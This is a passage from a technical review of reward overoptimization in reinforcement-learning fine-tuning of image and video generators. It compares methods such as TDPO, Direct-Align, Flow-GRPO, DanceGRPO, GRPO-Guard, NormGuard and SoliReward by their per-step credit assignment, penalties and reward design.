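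When human ratings are limited, they are probably most useful for comparing a few checkpoints from one run: the original model, the checkpoint where the second reward peaks, and a later checkpoint where the training reward is higher. If people prefer the later checkpoint, the drop in the second reward wrongly suggested overoptimization. The ImageReward paper came close to this design in its human comparisons of RAFT after each of three rounds of training.

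## Which denoising steps carry the exploitation

A second reward or a human rating can show that training went too far, but not which denoising steps caused the damage. Many researchers suspect the last steps because they determine texture and color, and harsh texture and color are the usual signs of overoptimization.

### What the steps decide

The first steps determine the layout: how many objects there are, where they are, and which areas are light or dark. Noise still hides finer detail at this stage. The last steps work on an almost finished picture, so they can change its surface details but hardly its composition. In video, the early steps also determine how things move.

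He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, measured how much each step affects a reward. They made 24 images for each of 200 prompts with a deterministic sampler, adding fresh randomness at only one step. PickScore varied most when they added the randomness in the first three steps and hardly at all when they added it near the end. Part of this difference comes from the sampler, which adds less noise at late steps.

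The finished image's score is therefore weak evidence of whether a late step helped. Suppose the score is the sum of independent, normally distributed contributions from all the steps. If one step causes half of the variation in the score, its contribution falls on the same side of average as the total 75 percent of the time. If it causes 1 percent of the variation, this happens 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. DDPO gives every step the advantage computed from the total score, so it would often reinforce a harmful late step because the layout was good.

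### Trained on one step, active in many

DRaFT-1 looks like the clearest case of late-step training, because its gradient comes from the last step alone. To test when the fine-tuned weights take effect during sampling, Clark and colleagues started with the original weights and switched to the fine-tuned ones for the last M of 50 steps, using seven values of M from 2 to 50. The images changed substantially only when the fine-tuned weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. They also tried the reverse, switching from the fine-tuned weights to the original ones, and found that using the fine-tuned weights early mattered too.

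Exploitation extends beyond the last denoising steps, even when the training signal comes from them. All the steps share the same weights, so training on the last ones also alters the earlier ones, and small changes add up over many steps. If each step contributed equally to the change in the image, the last two of 50 would account for only 4 percent of it.

The weaker claim that the last steps supply the misleading gradients could still be true. The ablation doesn't show whether it is, because Clark's team judged sample images by eye and looked for any change, good or bad. Scoring the same seven settings with the training reward and a second reward would show whether the harmful changes build up at different steps from the useful ones.

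Which steps carry the exploitation probably also depends on the reward. A late step can make skin glossy, but it can't easily put lettering above a group of turtles or fill a bowl with strawberries, because those exploits require changes before the layout is set.

### A critic for every step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, suspected that overoptimization comes partly from using one final score for every step. Their method, TDPO, adds a critic, a small network that predicts the final score from a noisy image. The reward for a step is

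Tₜ = R(x₀, c) − V(xₜ, c)

where R is the score of the finished image and V is the critic's prediction. A step earns credit when the picture turns out better than the critic expected. The critic has five layers on top of the reward model's own image encoder, and it learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. TDPO also updates the generator separately for each denoising step, which makes 100 updates per epoch instead of the two in standard DDPO.

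TDPO's critic, like DDPO's subtraction of the average score, doesn't change the goal of training, apart from the effects of clipping. This is because the critic's prediction depends only on the image before the denoising step. If TDPO reduces overoptimization, it must do so by changing the path the model takes during training.

The full method, TDPO-R, also resets part of the critic at intervals. Zhang's team intended this to address primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning networks to overfit their earliest experience. They measured each critic neuron's average activity relative to the rest of its layer, and classed the neuron as dormant if the value was zero and active otherwise. The dormant share rose slowly during training, and neurons that went dormant stayed dormant.

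Earlier research on reinforcement learning treated dormant neurons as wasted capacity and recommended resetting them to random weights. In experiments by Zhang's team, resetting dormant neurons made overoptimization worse. Resetting all the neurons also made it worse, though less so, while resetting only the active ones reduced it. TDPO-R therefore resets the active neurons every ten epochs. The team suggests that dormant neurons keep the critic from fitting a flawed reward too closely.

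This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from intervening on each group of neurons. Disruption alone can't explain the benefit, since resetting every neuron disrupts the critic at least as much. But the finding applies to a small critic. The generator's LoRA layers had almost no dormant neurons, and resetting their active ones badly hindered learning.

For the cross-reward tests, Zhang's team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and tracked another:

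- the LAION aesthetic score, tested with ImageReward
- HPSv2, tested with PickScore
- PickScore, tested with HPSv2

In all three, TDPO and TDPO-R did better on the second reward than DDPO and AlignProp as the training reward rose. The advantage held for eight animals absent from the training prompts. Resetting active neurons also worked better than adding a KL penalty to TDPO. DDPO with 100 updates per epoch learned faster than the standard version but overoptimized more, so frequent updates were not what reduced overoptimization.

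Zhang's team published these results as curves from runs with a single random seed. They also compared sample images at an aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp's images all had the same style, and DDPO's had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for sharks and fish. TDPO's images varied more.

The DAV experiments described earlier tested TDPO independently, with less favorable results. At about the same aesthetic score, TDPO's ImageReward was only slightly higher than DDPO's, and the difference was far smaller than DDPO's variation between runs. TDPO's images were also less diverse than DDPO's at any checkpoint. The runs are labeled TDPO rather than TDPO-R, which suggests that they left out the neuron reset, so TDPO-R might have done better.

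### Training early steps with a clear picture

Gradient methods usually avoid early steps because a one-step prediction from a very noisy latent is too poor to score. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, from Tencent, describes a way around this called Direct-Align. The program takes a clean image x₀ and adds known noise ε, which gives xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε. The generator removes only a small amount δ of that noise, using its estimate ε_θ, and the program subtracts the rest exactly. The recovered image is

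x̂ = x₀ + (δ/αₜ) · (ε − ε_θ)

The error in an ordinary one-step prediction scales with σₜ instead of δ. At 95 percent noise (σₜ = 0.95) and δ = 0.025, the same mistake by the generator therefore produces an error 38 times smaller in Direct-Align. This lets the reward model score a clear picture even when the trained step is early. Direct-Align also gives less weight to rewards from late steps.

The Tencent team used this method to compare steps, with PickScore as the reward and the late-step discount switched off. They trained one model on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one on the cleanest quarter (the late steps) and one on the whole range. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three models' images and marked the worst one if any looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked images from the late-step model much more often, and still marked a considerable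 number from the model trained on the whole range.

This is the most direct evidence that late-step gradients do more visible damage. However, the team does not report matching the three models on PickScore, so early-step training may have looked safer partly because it raised the reward less.

Their main experiment shows that adding early steps isn't enough. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including DanceGRPO, a group-relative policy-gradient method. Five annotators graded the images for each of 500 prompts. The last two columns give the share of top grades.

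| Model | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | DeQA quality | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 4.29 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 4.30 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 4.24 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 4.35 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 4.37 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 4.28 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

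Direct-Align raised the training reward, PickScore and DeQA, yet people gave its images fewer top grades than the original model's.

SRPO, the team's full method, combines Direct-Align with a different reward. It scores each image twice, once with a desired quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. Any bonus the reward model gives to saturated color appears in both scores and largely cancels out. Top grades for realism rose almost fivefold, while the plain HPSv2.1 score did not change. Since Direct-Align alone did worse than the original model, the new reward probably accounts for most of the gain. The choice of steps may also contribute, because realism fell when the team left out the early steps. The added words also target realism, one of the qualities the annotators graded.

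### Giving each step its own reward

Policy-gradient methods can reach early steps without special reconstruction, but they have the credit problem described above. TempFlow-GRPO addresses it by branching. The sampler runs deterministically to step k, adds several random perturbations there, and finishes each branch deterministically, so any difference in score between the branches comes from step k. The method branches this way at every step, with four starting noises and six branches from each.

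They also change how much each step counts. In the standard method, the size of a step's gradient is proportional to

√(Δk · (1 − k) / k)

where k is now the remaining noise level, from 1 down to 0, and Δk is the size of the step. With equal step sizes, a step at k = 0.1 counts nine times as much as one at k = 0.9. Standard training thus puts the most weight on the steps that affect the reward least. He's team multiply each step's loss by its noise level, which leaves a gradient proportional to Δk alone. GRPO-Guard, covered in the next section, corrects a related imbalance.

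On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 updates, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.88. The new weights alone raised the score at 1,200 updates from 0.82 to 0.92. This gain makes sense because GenEval checks objects and their positions, which the early steps determine. With HPSv3 as the reward for FLUX.1-dev, TempFlow-GRPO matched 300 updates of Flow-GRPO in 80, with a lower KL divergence from the original model.

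He and colleagues mainly report the rewards they trained on, along with the divergence and some sample images, so their results show faster optimization but don't show that exploitation fell. In their work on reward score matching, Lee and colleagues treat the branches as a way to estimate the eventual reward from a noisy image. On that view, branching follows the same flawed proxy reward with less noise.

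DenseGRPO also trains all the steps, but it measures what each one adds. Deng and colleagues take the noisy image before and after a step, finish both deterministically and score the results. The step's reward is the gain

ΔRₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ

The gains along a path add up to the final score minus the score of the image that the same starting noise would have produced without added randomness. When the noise setting was the same at every step, the randomness added near the end of sampling lowered the score on every path that Deng's team plotted. They therefore adjust the noise at each step until gains and losses are about equally common.

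DenseGRPO depends on accurate intermediate scores. It did worse than Flow-GRPO when the finished image was predicted in a single step. Running all the remaining steps gave the best result but took 19 GPU hours per 20 updates instead of 11.

The GenEval and text-recognition runs described earlier lost some image quality. The trade-off is easier to see in the PickScore run because Deng's team also tested CoCA, which divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar each step's latent is to the final latent. All columns except the first use general prompts from DrawBench.

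| Model | PickScore (training reward) | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward | DeQA quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.72 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 4.07 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.31 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 4.22 |
| Flow-GRPO with CoCA | 23.63 | 6.22 | 1.32 | 4.16 |
| DenseGRPO | 24.64 | 6.35 | 1.41 | 4.06 |

Flow-GRPO improved technical quality, while DenseGRPO left it at about the original model's level. The other two preference measures kept rising, so the model did not collapse, and Deng's team acknowledge only slight reward hacking in some tasks. But more precise credit assignment raised the proxy reward without reducing the damage, at least at these checkpoints. Comparing DeQA scores at equal PickScore would show whether DenseGRPO does more harm for the same reward or has only optimized the reward further.

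### Rewards that read noisy latents

Another option is a reward model that can score an unfinished output. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one from the first eight blocks of Wan2.1, an open video generator that already processes noisy latents. They added random amounts of noise to generated videos that annotators had labeled as having acceptable or unacceptable motion, then trained the model to predict the labels. It was right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a vision-language reward model scoring finished videos.

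Accuracy stayed above 83 percent even in the noisiest fifth of the range, where little of the video is visible. Some of that accuracy may come from the prompt and the supplied first frame, since some scenes are harder to animate than others. A reward based on these clues would do little to improve the generator.

Mi's team trains with a method called PRFL, which stops sampling at a random step, scores the noisy latent and backpropagates through that one step without decoding the video. To limit overoptimization, PRFL alternates these updates with ordinary supervised training on real videos. The team also ran versions that applied the reward only to the first, middle or last third of the steps. The table gives results on the team's own 100 test prompts, and the last column also includes two public benchmarks.

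| Steps trained on the reward | Videos the reward model accepts | Amount of motion | Human anatomy | Average of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 89 | 22 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| None (supervised training only) | 92 | 44 | 92.8 | 84.8 |
| First third | 85 | 51 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| Middle third | 92 | 51 | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Last third | 93 | 44 | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| All | 92 | 68 | 94.7 | 89.6 |

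The middle, last and full versions allow a comparison at roughly equal proxy reward, since the reward model accepted 92 or 93 of each version's videos. Training on all the steps gave more motion and better anatomy than training on only the middle or last third. In a separate study with 30 participants and 25 prompts, people also preferred full PRFL to supervised training and to a version of ReFL that scores only the first frame.

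None of these runs is clearly overoptimized, so they can't show that PRFL prevents overoptimization. The supervised baseline also accounts for much of the improvement. Training on the last third did about as well as supervised training with no reward, and training on the first third had a lower average and lowered the model's own training reward.

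## Group-relative reinforcement learning for image and video models

Most of the recent policy-gradient experiments described so far used Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO or a variant of one of them. Both methods appeared in May 2025 and adapt group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to image and video generators. GRPO had worked well for improving language models at mathematics and coding. It makes several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need a critic network.

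### Making a flow model random

DDPO raises the probability of individual denoising steps. In a flow model, only the starting noise is random, so the steps are deterministic and have no probabilities for training to raise.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by adding fresh noise at every step and removing some of the old noise to make room for it. Let xₜ be the latent at noise level t, v the predicted velocity and h the length of the step. Because v estimates the noise minus the clean image, the combination ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v is an estimate of the noise in the latent. One step is then

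xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · v − (σₜ² h / 2t) · ε̂ + σₜ √h · ε

The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes some extra noise, and the last adds new random noise ε. For very short steps, the removal and addition balance exactly, so latents at each noise level have the same distribution as with the deterministic sampler. For longer steps, the match is approximate. With t = 0.5, h = 0.1 and σₜ = 0.7, even a perfect noise estimate would leave a noise level of 0.415 instead of 0.4.

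Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known width, so DDPO's formula for the log-probability applies. The KL divergence from the reference model also has a simple form for each step:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₜ² h)

Here μ_θ and μ_ref are the means that the two models compute from the same latent. The result is a weighted squared difference between their velocities, which takes little computation.

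In the text-rendering runs, adding too little noise slowed learning because the images in a group were too similar, while adding far too much ruined the images and training failed. Liu and colleagues also trained with 10 denoising steps while keeping the usual 40 for the final images, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, applies the same idea to both diffusion and flow models. Unlike Flow-GRPO, it starts all images in a group from the same noise, and its standard version has no KL penalty. Both differences affect overoptimization.

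### Standardizing within the group

GRPO standardizes rewards as DDPO does: an image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The division puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale. It also removes all information about whether the differences within a group were large or small, as two invented groups of four images show:

| Image | Reward in a close group | Reward in a spread-out group | Advantage in either group |
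|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.00 | 20 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 22.01 | 21 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 22.02 | 22 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.05 | 25 | 1.60 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer image 4 to image 1 about 99 percent of the time in the spread-out group, but only 51 percent of the time in the close group. GRPO still reinforces image 4 equally strongly in both.

Small errors in the reward therefore become large errors in training. Suppose the reward model overrates image 3 by 0.04, perhaps because its sky is slightly more saturated. Its advantage rises from 0 to 0.02 in the spread-out group, but from 0 to 1.18 in the close group, where it becomes the most strongly reinforced of the four images.

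This problem probably gets worse as training goes on. Once a generator's outputs start to look alike, their rewards are close together and the remaining differences may be mostly error, but the advantages don't shrink to reflect this. Pref-GRPO addresses the problem by replacing scores with comparisons between pairs of images. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerators of the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes VGPO, which uses the absolute size of the rewards to keep a training signal in groups with similar scores.

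### Training with and without the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO's main evidence on overoptimization comes from an ablation of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty, and measured image quality on the general prompts of DrawBench.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA quality | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward |
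|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text recognition | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text recognition | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval runs reached the same accuracy, but the DeQA quality score fell by 1.30 points without the penalty and by only 0.06 with it. Most of the quality loss was therefore unnecessary for reaching that accuracy. The text-recognition runs show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

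According to the paper, stopping the unpenalized run early would not have given the same result, because the penalized run eventually reached the full reward while keeping its quality, though it needed longer training. The team had to tune the penalty to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and they still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

The PickScore runs failed differently. Without the penalty, every quality measure in the table rose above the original model's level, which the team attributes to overlap between PickScore and the measures. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The measures could not detect this because each scores one image at a time. The penalty prevented the collapse and reduced PickScore by 0.1 points.

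The penalized GenEval model also generalized to object counts and types left out of its training. It trained on prompts for two, three or four objects, and its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13 to 48 percent. On types of object it had not trained on, its overall GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90.

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, left the penalty out of DanceGRPO because they saw very little difference in performance without it. The two findings can be reconciled, because DanceGRPO's image experiments mostly used preference models and CLIP similarity as rewards, and in Flow-GRPO's PickScore runs the penalty also made little difference to quality scores. The penalty did preserve diversity in those runs, but a comparison of reward or quality scores can miss that effect.

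In DanceGRPO, training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered CLIP similarity from 0.405 to 0.376 and GenEval from 0.66 to 0.56. It also gave the images an unnatural, "oily" look. Adding CLIP similarity as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.69 and made the images look more natural, but HPSv2.1 reached only 0.343. The same HPSv2.1-only training improved both CLIP similarity and GenEval on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a much weaker model. A reward that looks safe in tests on an old generator can therefore still damage a newer one, which has more prompt-matching ability to lose.

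### Clipping that never limits the good images

Both methods use DDPO's clipping, which sets an upper limit on the probability ratio for good images and a lower limit for bad ones. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in flow models only the lower limit had any effect.

The reason lies in the bell curve. Suppose a step has width s, the old model's mean is μ_old, and an update has moved the mean by a distance d. If the sampler drew μ_old + s · ε, the logarithm of the probability ratio is

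log ρ = −‖d‖² / (2s²) − (d · ε) / s

The second term averages to zero, but the first is never positive, so any change in the model tends to push ratios below 1. For a sample that did not influence the update, the chance of a ratio above 1 is 31 percent when the mean has moved by one step width and 2 percent when it has moved by four. In a latent of 16,384 numbers, changing each by only about 3 percent of the step width is enough to move the mean by four widths.

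Wang's team counted how often each limit applied during Flow-GRPO training. No ratio exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step, so that limit never restrained the reinforcement of good images. Ratios fell below the lower limit almost only at the last step.

Their correction adds back the missing ‖d‖² / (2s²) and multiplies the result by s, which leaves −d · ε, a quantity that is centered on zero and no longer depends on the width of the step. They also reweight the steps, because Flow-GRPO's gradients were about 20 times larger at some steps than at others. The new weights reduce that ratio to about 2.5. They tested the method without a KL penalty and compared it with the standard methods after equal numbers of updates. The quality score in this table averages HPSv2, ImageReward and a third preference model, with the original generator set to 1.

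| Generator and training reward | Reward, standard method | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, standard method | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text recognition | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
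| FLUX.1-dev, text recognition | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

At nearly equal reward, GRPO-Guard did less damage in every run. Human evaluators also clearly preferred its image quality when they compared 100 pairs of images on each of the GenEval and text-recognition tasks. It didn't prevent the damage entirely, as the first run still ended 11 percent below the original generator. These experiments don't show whether repaired clipping works better than a well-tuned KL penalty.

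The quality score does not reflect some visible defects. In the PickScore run with the standard method, it rose by 16 percent even though faces were almost identical from one image to the next and bodies had distorted proportions. Wang and colleagues call it the gold score, but it averages the scores of preference models much like the one they trained on.

They also found that in an overoptimized Flow-GRPO model, the early denoising steps settled too soon on simple layouts with only the main subjects, and the final steps left noise and artifacts behind. When they used TempFlow-GRPO's step weights in the text-rendering run, the reward rose faster, but quality began to fall much earlier. So the faster learning that He and colleagues reported can also mean faster overoptimization.

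Wang's team acknowledge that better clipping can't correct a reward that scores bad images highly.

### Velocities that grow too large

*NORMGUARD* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) traces oversharpened, high-contrast images to the generator predicting longer velocities. After fine-tuning on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium predicted velocities 5 to 15 percent longer than before at every noise level. This happened with DPO and with two other methods, NFT and AWM, that repeat flow-matching training on the model's own images with weights based on reward.

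A short calculation shows why longer velocities matter. The finished latent x₀ is the starting noise ε minus the total displacement D along the path. If every velocity becomes longer by a fraction δ without changing direction, the new latent is

x₀′ = ε − (1 + δ) · D = (1 + δ) · x₀ − δ · ε

Its variance is roughly 1 + 2δ times the original, so velocities 10 percent longer increase the variance by about 20 percent. In the decoded picture, this extra variation appears as deeper shadows, brighter highlights and stronger edges. Pan's team found that the variance of brightness in finished images rose by 24 percent in one setting and 46 percent in another. The 46 percent increase is more than a uniform lengthening of 15 percent would predict, so the decoder or some other change must contribute.

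High classifier-free guidance also lengthens velocities, which can be corrected by scaling them back during sampling. After reward fine-tuning, however, scaling the velocities back to their original length left PickScore almost unchanged, and the images were still oversharpened and had unnatural lighting. The team thinks this is because the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities during training.

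NormGuard therefore adds a penalty during training:

λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v_ref‖²) / ‖v_ref‖²)

The penalty is 0.21λ for a velocity 10 percent longer than the reference model's and zero for a shorter one. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't discourage changes of direction. To check whether it would also remove useful learning, the team estimated how lengthening the velocities affects the reward in 6,400 samples. The effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with an average close to zero.

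The comparison covered seven combinations of generator, method and reward, each trained with and without the penalty. Two vision-language judges preferred the penalized model in all seven, though by only 5 points in the closest cases. PickScore and HPSv2 barely changed. A detector of AI-generated images rated the penalized model's pictures as more realistic in six of the seven. Adding the penalty also helped models that already had a KL penalty, and stopping the unpenalized run earlier didn't produce results as good.

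The judges compared only fine-tuned models with each other, so their comparisons don't show whether NormGuard keeps images as good as the original generator's. Pan and colleagues leave Flow-GRPO out of their study because its gradient goes through probability ratios. It isn't known whether Flow-GRPO lengthens velocities in the same way, but the harsh contrast in some of its overoptimized images is a reason to check.

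### Why still videos score well

A video reward has to cover everything an image reward does, plus motion, physics and whether bodies keep their shape. These goals conflict. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, describes a trade-off between stability and expressiveness. It also reports that reliable training data on how videos change over time are scarce and expensive.

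A video model can avoid motion errors by generating still clips. Suppose each second of movement has a 20 percent chance of producing a visible defect, such as a bent arm. A clip with five seconds of movement is then free of these defects only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), while a still clip always is. A reward that mainly penalizes defects therefore favors the still clip. Averaging an image reward over frames can also favor still clips. The average can't exceed the score of the best frame, so repeating that frame for the whole clip always scores at least as well as the original video.

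Experiments from late 2026 confirm that generators exploit this. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports that training on combined HPSv3 scores for the frames raised the reward but reduced dynamic degree, a VBench measure of how many clips contain substantial motion. The baseline method ended at 4.86, so almost every clip was nearly still. A reward for movement between frames slowed the decline but didn't stop it. GraftOOD's own method, which adds videos from other generators to the training data, reached 44.41 with a lower HPSv3 score (7.32 instead of 8.10). The paper cautions that a higher dynamic degree doesn't necessarily mean the motion is better.

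More surprisingly, GraftOOD found the same decline when the reward was the motion-quality score from VideoAlign, a reward model designed for video. DanceGRPO had fine-tuned HunyuanVideo, an open generator, on this score and raised it from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper calls this a 181 percent gain, but a percentage means little for a score with no natural zero. The score alone also can't show whether the motion improved or there was just less of it. Human artists' judgments are better evidence than the score, and artists shown videos for 200 prompts consistently preferred the fine-tuned model.

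*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) tested whether a motion scorer's ratings match human judgments. The researchers altered videos to suppress or fake their motion and asked people to compare versions. An existing motion-quality scorer matched the majority choice only 23 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it systematically rated the wrong version higher. Fine-tuning an editing model on a combined reward cut motion by 61 percent on videos with genuine movement, even as a measure of text matching improved.

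The paper's new reward model, which also uses changes between frames, matched human judgments 87 percent of the time and kept motion near its original level during fine-tuning. But on pairs of unaltered videos, it matched them only 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the older scorer. It seems to have learned to detect these particular alterations without getting better at evaluating motion in general, though the whole test had only 100 trials.

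Video rewards do not always favor still clips. The amount of motion rose in the latent-reward experiments by Mi and colleagues, and some developers now reward movement explicitly. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes six separate rewards, one of which uses a vision-language model to grade motion intensity and counter static, image-like clips.

Starting noise also matters more for video than for images. Xue and colleagues found that giving each video in a group different starting noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training, so DanceGRPO uses the same noise for the whole group. When the noise differs, much of the difference in reward presumably comes from the scene each video happened to begin with, and training then reinforces every later step of the videos that began with a better scene.

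Judge models can also reward motion that looks right but is wrong. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to show an agent navigating a maze. With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, the generator learned to make the agent move confidently along plausible but incorrect paths. A rule-based reward that gave partial credit for following the correct path made training stable. Rewarding only complete success helped much less, because most attempts received no reward. Such rules can be written for mazes, but not yet for qualities such as whether a dancer's arm bends naturally.

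### Better labels for video rewards

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a video reward harder to exploit by changing both its labels and its loss. Annotators marked each video as pass or fail on physical plausibility, distorted bodies or matching the prompt. The training set has 250,000 videos, and the test set has another 50,000 from other generators. In a trial with five annotators, agreement was 77 percent for pass-or-fail labels and 55 percent for comparisons between two videos.

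The labels become training pairs by matching any video that passed with any that failed, even if their prompts differ. For such a pair, the usual Bradley–Terry loss pushes the passing video's score higher. It places no limit on how much higher, so one passing video can score far above another because of some irrelevant feature, and a generator can then exploit that feature. SoliReward therefore adds pairs of two passing videos and treats them as ties. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ(Δ) the corresponding Bradley–Terry probability, the loss for a tie is

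−½ · log σ(Δ) − ½ · log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Lian's team don't treat two failing videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

Adding ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which rose from 77.6 to 78.3 percent. It made a larger difference when the team used the reward to fine-tune HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO:

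| Training reward | VideoAlign motion quality | VBench-2.0 human fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.10 | 0.843 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | 0.16 | 0.870 |
| SoliReward without ties | 0.17 | 0.869 |
| SoliReward with ties | 0.33 | 0.900 |

Lian and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to smaller advantages for the top-scoring videos in each group. GRPO standardizes the scores within each group, so compressing them all equally would have no effect. Ties help only if they change the shape of the distribution so that no single video scores far above the rest. In a group of 16, a video that scores above 15 tied videos has an advantage of 3.9. If eight videos tie for the top score and the other eight tie below them, each of the top eight has an advantage of 1.

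The model trained with SoliReward scored higher on VideoAlign's motion quality than the model trained on that score. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't include the amount of motion. VideoAlign's score can rise as videos become stiller, and a person who hardly moves is easier to draw correctly, so reduced motion could explain part of the improvement in both columns.

*Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) also starts from disagreement among annotators. It uses a public set of 8,799 videos that four people rated on several qualities. Of the 1,638 ratings of motion effects, 703 failed the team's consistency test. The team trained a scorer on the consistent ratings and used it to correct the others. The final reward model predicts a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number.

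The training loss includes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. In principle, this would let a reward model represent a video that people disagree about. But the target for each video is a single corrected score, and for a single target y the squared distance is

W² = (mean − y)² + variance

Training therefore pushes the variance toward zero. The method mostly removes disagreement from the data before training, leaving little for its predicted distribution to represent. On 100 held-out pairs, including the distance in the loss raised accuracy on motion from 68.3 to 71.7 percent, a difference of about three pairs.

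Zhai's team also replaced GRPO's KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance from the reference model. They argue that a KL penalty at each denoising step encourages cautious videos with little motion. Their ablation on Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open generator, doesn't support this, since dynamic degree was 36.3 without a penalty and 36.5 with either one. The Wasserstein penalty raised the average over seven VBench measures from 68.0 to 69.6, mainly through better scenes, spatial relations and subject consistency. Corrected labels added about a point to the average with either Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO. These are small gains on automatic measures.

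### Updating the reward beside the generator

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the generator's outputs move away from the videos the reward model was trained on. One remedy is to keep training the reward model alongside the generator. *SHIFT* (March 2026) does this for video with adversarial updates, in which the reward model learns from the generator's latest outputs. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea to reward models that take noisy latents as input. It uses reward backpropagation instead of GRPO but addresses the same failure.

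Su's team first trained Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed latent reward, with ordinary training on real videos as a safeguard:

| Updates | Latent reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

Consistency rose because the subject of a nearly still video hardly changes. Without the safeguard, training failed much faster, with videos blurring after about 15 updates and collapsing by 100. After 500 updates in the run with the safeguard, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.75 and real ones at 0.55 on average. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, generated videos occupied a separate region of the reward model's internal feature space, where it had no training examples and gave uniformly high scores.

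CoRe updates the reward model ten times for every update of the generator. Each update uses a good real video, a poor real video and a newly generated one, all for the same prompt. If ℓ is the reward model's raw score, the loss is

log(1 + exp(ℓ_generated − ℓ_good)) + ½ · log(1 + exp(ℓ_poor − ℓ_good))

The first term keeps the generated video's score below the good real video's score. On its own, it would train the reward model only to distinguish real videos from generated ones, perhaps by an invisible artifact. The second term keeps the model sensitive to differences in quality among real videos.

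The reward term in the generator's loss is max(0, ℓ_good − ℓ_generated), so it provides no gradient once the generated video scores as well as the real one. This was the case for 44 percent of generator updates. Ordinary preference scores have no such cutoff. Two further terms keep the generated video's features close to the real video's and continue the ordinary flow-matching training.

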